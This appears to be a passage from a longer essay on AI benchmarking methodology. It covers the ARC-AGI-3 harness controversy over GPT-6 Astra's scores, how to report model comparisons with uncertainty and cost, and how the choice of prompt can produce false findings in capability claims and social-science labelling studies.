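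In September 2026, one model received two very different official scores on the same benchmark on the same day. The difference came from the harness, not from the prompt optimizers discussed so far.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. Its score on a level depends on the number of moves a person needs divided by the number the model needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula squares this ratio, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the person earns only 25% for the level. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

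ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, originally gave every model the same minimal harness and kept custom ones off the official leaderboard, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who build software around it. It had some evidence for this policy, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one new to them.

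#### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI challenged the minimal harness in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two causes of the low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

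OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long history. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different vendors could make a comparison unequal, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

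That distinction is sensible because a harness with hints about the games would not help with other work, while a better memory is useful in any long task.

#### The results of September 3

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. The table gives some of the scores, and the cost of each run, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

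| Reasoning level | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning levels because ARC Prize quoted the best run for each harness, but the gap is still 36 points when both run at the maximum level. The adapter runs were also cheaper, so a customer who can use these features has no reason not to.

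OpenAI's launch announcement said that Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Reporting this score follows from the company's argument in July, since people who use Astra through Codex also get the memory features. ARC Prize instead treats the scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with features its own provider designed. ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

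Both readings are defensible, depending on the buyer. The 99.9% is more relevant to a Codex customer, and the 62.7% to a developer whose software sends requests to several companies' models through one basic interface. Neither score can be used to tell how Astra would compare with a rival with equally good memory features, because the September report gives adapter results only for Astra.

#### What happened afterwards

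Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, which it scored with the memory features, with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done this. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. With the memory features for both, they are 99.9% and 38.3%, although Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on a semi-private set. Astra's improvement over Sol is large in both comparisons, but it is about 55 or 62 points rather than 92.

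ARC Prize promised to publish both kinds of result from then on. By September 9, its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* described both harnesses and plotted each score against cost.

Other companies then applied harnesses to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported that the model scored 99.95% with it and completed every level. According to TNW, a harness from Nvidia also cleared every level with the same model. If these results hold up on unfamiliar games, Astra's lead over Opus 5, which is more than 30 points with the Standard harness, would disappear for any customer with a good harness.

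Self-reported community scores may not hold up. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that the foundation can't verify them, and that community results on ARC-AGI-3 come from a public set of games. Anyone building a harness can study those games, including whoever built the one that scored 97.1% with Opus 4.6. Rerunning that harness on the semi-private games would show whether its score holds up.

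The comparisons in OpenAI's launch announcement also changed. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found five altered figures. One cybersecurity score for Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model. A mathematics score for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run.

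That explanation is plausible, but a vendor that publishes a comparison chooses which of those varying figures to print for its rivals as well as itself. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published score. Buyers would also be safer with a comparison from someone who sells none of the models.

### What a comparison should print

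A useful comparison includes each model's score with the default prompt, its score after an equal amount of prompt search, its cost per task, and the uncertainty in the difference between the models' scores. If it also includes a vendor's own best setup, that result needs its own row with the harness named, so that readers don't compare it with a rival's default score. In the following made-up example, an evaluator tests two models on the same 400 held-out questions.

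| | Model A | Model B | A minus B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 70% | 66% | 4 points (−0.6 to 8.6) |
| Average after five equal searches | 73% | 79% | −6 points (−10.8 to −1.2) |
| Cost per task, default prompt | $0.020 | $0.040 | −$0.020 |
| Cost per task, tuned prompt | $0.024 | $0.054 | −$0.030 |

The evaluator should choose the default prompt before seeing any scores and publish it. For the tuned scores, readers need to know the optimizer, the number of trials and the number of labelled cases.

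#### The uncertainty of the difference

Separate margins of error for each model are less useful than one for the difference. With the default prompts, let b be the number of questions that only Model A got right and c the number that only Model B got right. With n questions in total, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, b is 52 and c is 36. The difference is 16/400, or 4 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The interval includes zero, so Model A's lead could be luck.

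After tuning, the luck of the searches matters too. Suppose that the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 2.1 points to the difference, and that each model's held-out score varies from search to search with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five searches for each model, the standard error of the difference is

√(2.1² + 2²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 2.5 points

Model B's lead of 6 points is then fairly secure. If the evaluator had run only one search for each model, the standard error would have been about 3.5 points, and the interval would have included zero. Neither Aali and colleagues nor Sadjoli and colleagues repeated their searches, so their results don't account for variation between searches. That variation can be much larger than in the example, as it was when Zehle and colleagues ran EvoPromptGA on GSM8K.

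#### The cost per task

Cost can separate models that have the same score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Argon and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines several benchmarks. An average task cost $1.99 with Argon and $3.26 with Astra. But Google was charging half price at launch, and at full price Argon would cost $3.98, more than Astra. A comparison should therefore give the date and say whether the price is temporary.

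The price per token alone would also have been misleading. Argon averaged 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000, so Argon's advantage depended entirely on cheaper tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, one point less than either, but cost about 74 cents per task, a saving that would matter more to many buyers than the one-point difference.

The cost of tuning also belongs in the calculation:

cost per task = running cost + (cost of the search and the labels) / number of tasks

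Zehle and colleagues estimate that an EvoPrompt search with Claude Opus 4 costs $300. That adds 30 cents per task for a firm with 1,000 tasks and 0.03 cents per task for a firm with a million. Small firms may therefore do better with the default prompt, even when they have the skill to tune it.

In the made-up comparison, a buyer who won't tune has no good evidence that either model is more accurate, and should probably take Model A because it costs half as much. A firm that will tune, and has enough tasks to make the search cost negligible, should work out what an error costs it. For every 100 tasks, Model B costs $3 more and gets about six more right, which is about 50 cents per extra correct answer. Given the interval, the true price could be from about 28 cents to $2.50. If a mistake costs the firm $20 to fix, Model B is the better purchase across that range.

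## Choosing the score for a scientific claim

A buyer needs a forecast for one product, but researchers usually want to make a more general claim, such as that a model can write proofs, cannot track cause and effect, or flatters its users. Whether an optimized score supports such a claim depends on whether the claim is about one prompt, every prompt or the average prompt. In the table, S(p) is again the true score of prompt p, and t is the minimum score that counts as doing the task.

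| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt makes the model do X | S(p) ≥ t for at least one allowed prompt | One prompt with a held-out score clearly above t |
| The model cannot do X | S(p) < t for every allowed prompt | A broad search that failed, which a better search could still overturn |
| The model does X in ordinary use | The average of S(p) over users' prompts is at least t | Typical performance |
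| Method A beats method B | A scores higher than B after the same tuning | Held-out scores from equal searches |

### Can, cannot and usually does

An optimizer is well suited to showing that some prompt works, because it searches for one. But the prompt has to work across many questions, since one correct reply could be luck. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program that picks every word at random. It would eventually produce a correct proof, but that wouldn't mean it could do mathematics. They make an exception for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, where a single instance may be a concern.

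Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder, because the best score found is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If a prompt fails on all of 300 attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%, but that limit doesn't apply to other prompts. A careful researcher would make a narrower claim, such as that none of 500 prompts, with and without worked examples and a calculator, got more than 2% of the problems right. Knowledge of how the system works can justify a stronger claim. For example, a model that receives only the first half of an unpublished report can't quote the last page, however good the prompt is.

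Some success rates also fall between "cannot" and "can". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one close to zero for tasks that are practically impossible for a model and a higher one for tasks it solves reliably. A model that succeeds on 12% of attempts falls between them. It would be true to say either that the model can't do the task reliably or that it sometimes can, so a researcher who makes either claim should also report the 12%.

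Claims about ordinary use often concern unwanted behavior. If an optimizer finds a prompt that makes a model flatter its users in 90% of replies, this shows that the model can flatter users, but it is almost no evidence of how often users encounter flattery. Estimating that rate requires a sample of the prompts users write. Harding and Sharadin likewise suggest reporting how often a model attempts a harmful task as well as whether it can succeed.

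### Revealing an ability or supplying it

Suppose a plain prompt scores 50% and an optimized one scores 74%. The new prompt may have brought out an ability that the model already had, or it may have contributed knowledge that the model lacked. A formula adapted from educational testing, based on one of the theories of capability that Jo and Wilson describe, shows why the two scores can't settle the question. Let m be the share of questions for which the model has the necessary skills, s the chance that it slips up on one of those questions, and g the chance that it guesses right on one of the others. The expected score is

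m × (1 − s) + (1 − m) × g

With g fixed at 0.1, a model with m = 0.8 and s = 0.4 scores 50%, and a prompt that cuts s to 0.1 raises the score to 74%. A model with m = 0.5 and s = 0.1 also scores 50%, and a prompt that teaches it enough to raise m to 0.8 also raises the score to 74%.

#### Harding and Sharadin's account

If "can" meant only that some prompt leads to reliable success, a model could pass any test whose answer key fits in the prompt. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin think that machine-learning researchers mostly use this simple definition, and they add a condition to it. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (which include the prompt), it reliably succeeds whenever an attempt at X is the best explanation of its output. "Attempt" here doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

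One way to test whether an output is an attempt at X is to change the input. Changes that matter to X should alter the output, and other changes should not. For example, suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply, 57, is correct. But if the user asks for 24 + 34 instead, the reply will still be 57, so the model wasn't adding.

A prompt that lists a benchmark's 200 questions with their answers is a little harder to detect. When the tester switches from one listed question to another, the reply changes and is still correct, and it stays correct if the tester lightly rewords the question. The tester can expose the copying only by asking a question that isn't on the list. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model with memorized answers has a specific ability in a setting where nobody asks new questions, but they deny that it has the general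 ability.

Expert hints are a harder case. Suppose a model calculates 40% of drug doses correctly with a plain prompt. A pharmacist then adds the formula for adjusting a dose to the patient's kidney function and a reminder to convert the units, and the score rises to 75%. The answer changes correctly when the tester changes the patient's weight and stays the same when the tester only rewords the question. The outputs pass the test, so on this account the model can calculate doses if its success rate is high enough to count as reliable.

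That verdict is reasonable if the claim is that the model can apply the formula, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model has learned the formula. The account excludes copying, but it doesn't separate what the model had learned from what the pharmacist supplied. A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by writing that the model can calculate doses when given the formula.

Worked examples can help a model use an ability it already has, or they can give it information it lacks. Harding and Sharadin think that examples, among other things, make the model attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Their view of examples is plausible when three examples show a familiar task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. But if a company sorts complaints by private codes, no model can have learned the codes beforehand,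 so it has to learn them from the examples.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure for evaluators also discards outputs that were not attempts at the task. This makes sense for refusals, but it gives evaluators a chance to discard inconvenient failures, so Harding and Sharadin want them to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. They also warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts. If a model attempts only 20 of 200 questions and gets 19 right, its 95% score is little evidence of how it would do on the other 180.

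#### Controls

The most basic control is to test on new questions, which should include some on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion whose words mostly appeared in the premises. When the researchers wrote questions on which those rules failed, its performance fell. An ordinary held-out set would not have revealed the problem, because the rules worked there too.

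Researchers can also limit what a prompt may contain. One search might allow only general instructions of up to 50 words, while another allows subject knowledge. If the best general prompt for the dose problems scores 70%, the model needed little of the pharmacist's help. If it scores 42%, her hints probably account for most of the gain. Limiting length alone isn't enough, because a single short formula may be all the model was missing.

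Giving the same hints to a weaker model helps show how much of the performance comes from the hints. The scores in this table are made up.

| Model | Plain prompt | With the pharmacist's hints |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 40% | 75% |
| Weaker model, first possible result | 12% | 70% |
| Weaker model, second possible result | 12% | 15% |

If the weaker model reaches 70%, the hints make the task easy for almost any model, and the 75% is poor evidence that the model under test has a special ability. If it stays at 15%, success depends on something the weaker model lacks, which could be medical knowledge or the ability to follow long instructions. A second task with equally long instructions but no medicine would help distinguish these explanations.

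### Comparing a model with people

Researchers who compare models with people have to decide how much help to give each side. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does with that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity. They may drop their favorite toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

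Better tests can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee might fail to speak English only because its vocal tract is unsuitable, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fair: putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. The last is closest to prompt optimization. In one study, people recognized objects in small pieces of photographs almost perfectly until the pieces shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. The accuracy of image-recognition networks declined gradually, an apparently basic difference. But both had been shown pieces chosen by testing people. When other researchers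 chose pieces by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports that Hu and Frank showed the extra demands of a task can hide what a language model is able to do. Andrew Lampinen re-examined a reported weakness in how models handle nested grammar, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the dog that the cat scratched barked". With a short prompt, the models no longer did worse than people. It would have been a mistake to treat the original score alone as evidence that the models lacked the ability.

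One objection to tuning the prompt is that it gives the model an advantage unless the human participants get comparable help. If people practise with feedback before the test, a prompt with a few examples may only give the model similar preparation. If they read one sentence of instructions and start, an optimizer that tries 500 prompts gives the model far more preparation than they had. Firestone's photograph example supports this objection, since the final comparison used pieces chosen for people on one side and pieces chosen for networks on the other.

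Researchers can answer the objection by tuning the instructions for people too. They would write several versions, try each on a pilot group, and give the best one to new participants. In this made-up example, they report all four scores.

| | Default wording | Wording chosen in pilot tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 62% | 78% |
| People | 70% | 83% |

People outscore the model by 8 points with the default wording and by 5 points when the wording is tuned for both. The model leads only if someone compares its tuned score with the untuned human score.

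A search over instructions for people can't be as long as a search over prompts. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. Many studies could still run a few pilot groups to find instructions that people misread. Cowley and colleagues also complain that studies may not report how many people took part or how expert they were, which makes a claim of "human-level" performance hard to interpret.

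Comparisons with humans can also be unfair to the machine. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics of AI have often measured machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise found that a human point of view can distort how researchers interpret results. The human score should come from people who took the same test, because a researcher's guess that anyone could do it may be wrong.

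### Showing that one method beats another

A paper on a new prompting method usually compares it with an older method, called the baseline. The researchers may have spent months adjusting their own method but given the baseline a single prompt copied from an earlier paper. The new method can then score higher, even on held-out questions, without being any better, like the vendor with the larger search in the earlier example.

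A comparison is misleading when it credits the method with a gain that came from the prompt search. Giving the baseline the same optimizer, tuning items and number of trials would fix most of this problem. Human effort is harder to equalize because few researchers record how many versions of their own method they tried and abandoned.

Which method wins may also depend on the search budget, as it did for the two models whose curves crossed in the study by Dodge and colleagues. Others can check a claim that states the budget, such as "Method A beats method B after 50 trials." If a paper omits the budget, a critic who finds the opposite after five trials may not be contradicting it.

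Harding and Sharadin apply similar reasoning to comparisons of models. They object to HELM's use of the same prompts for every model and would compare each model's abilities under the conditions in which it does best, excluding any prompt that gives away the answer. This is the right rule for a claim about what models can do, provided that the search for prompts is equally thorough for every model.

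### How the choice of prompt creates false findings

Social scientists increasingly use language models as instruments. A political scientist who wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones can use a model to label thousands of sentences instead of labeling them by hand. But the researcher has to choose a model and a prompt, and that choice can determine the result.

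Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, all with human labels, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the model's labels, and counted an error when the conclusions differed.

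| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall rate averages the error rates for cases where the human labels show no significant difference and cases where they do. The smallest Llama model's overall rate was hardly better than that of random labels. Even GPT-4o produced false positives about a quarter of the time, although the tests used the usual 5% significance level.

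These error rates apply to a researcher who picks a reasonable prompt without looking at the outcome. Someone who wants a particular result can produce errors far more often by choosing the model and prompt to get it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%.

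Those figures are less surprising given that 18 models with at least five prompts each make at least 90 combinations. If each combination had only a 5% chance of a false positive and their errors were independent, at least one of the 90 would produce a false positive 99% of the time. With the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses. Someone who uses only GPT-4o and tries five prompts still has far too high a chance of finding a false positive. The study's 26.3% rate implies a chance between 26% and 78%, depending on how much the prompts' errors overlap.

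The 31% also depends on treating the result from the human labels as the truth. A second team of human labelers might reach a different conclusion when the result is close to the significance threshold, where the models' errors were most common. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for this uncertainty. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, though going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's error rate by only 5 points.

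The study offers little support for better prompt writing as a remedy. Whether a prompt contained worked examples or detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. However, the analysis recorded only those two features of a prompt, so it couldn't detect the effect of a particular wording, which a dishonest researcher would exploit.

#### Fixing the procedure and reporting every prompt

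Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings before the analysis and report the results from every registered combination. Instead of naming one prompt, the plan could specify an optimizer, its search budget and a rule for choosing the winning prompt, as long as the rule uses accuracy on human-labelled texts. If the rule uses the size of the difference between the two parties, the search will find a prompt that exaggerates that difference.

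Reporting every prompt lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of prompt. If 14 of 15 prompts show a significant difference in the same direction, the finding is fairly robust to wording. If only two do, a paper that reported only one of those two would mislead its readers, even if its statistics were correct. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers state, among other things, which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed. A list of prompts would fit naturally on the card.

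Neither remedy makes the labels accurate, so a researcher who registers one prompt and uses it honestly still faces the error rates in the table. Human labels do more to reduce false positives. When Baumann and colleagues used only 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate fell to around 10%, but a sample that small misses more real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%.

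A prompt can make the same mistake on new texts, so held-out texts don't solve the problem either. Suppose that 30% of sentences in both parties' manifestos are about the economy, and that a model recognizes 90% of them. It also wrongly labels 10% of Labour's other sentences as economic, and 20% of the Conservatives'. The model will label 34% of all Labour sentences as economic, and 41% of all Conservative sentences. With 1,000 sentences from each party, that false difference is statistically significant, and it will probably appear again in another 1,000 from each.

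About 87% of the labels in this example are correct, so overall accuracy would look reassuring. The researcher needs to compare the error rates on human-labelled samples from each party before trusting any difference between the parties.
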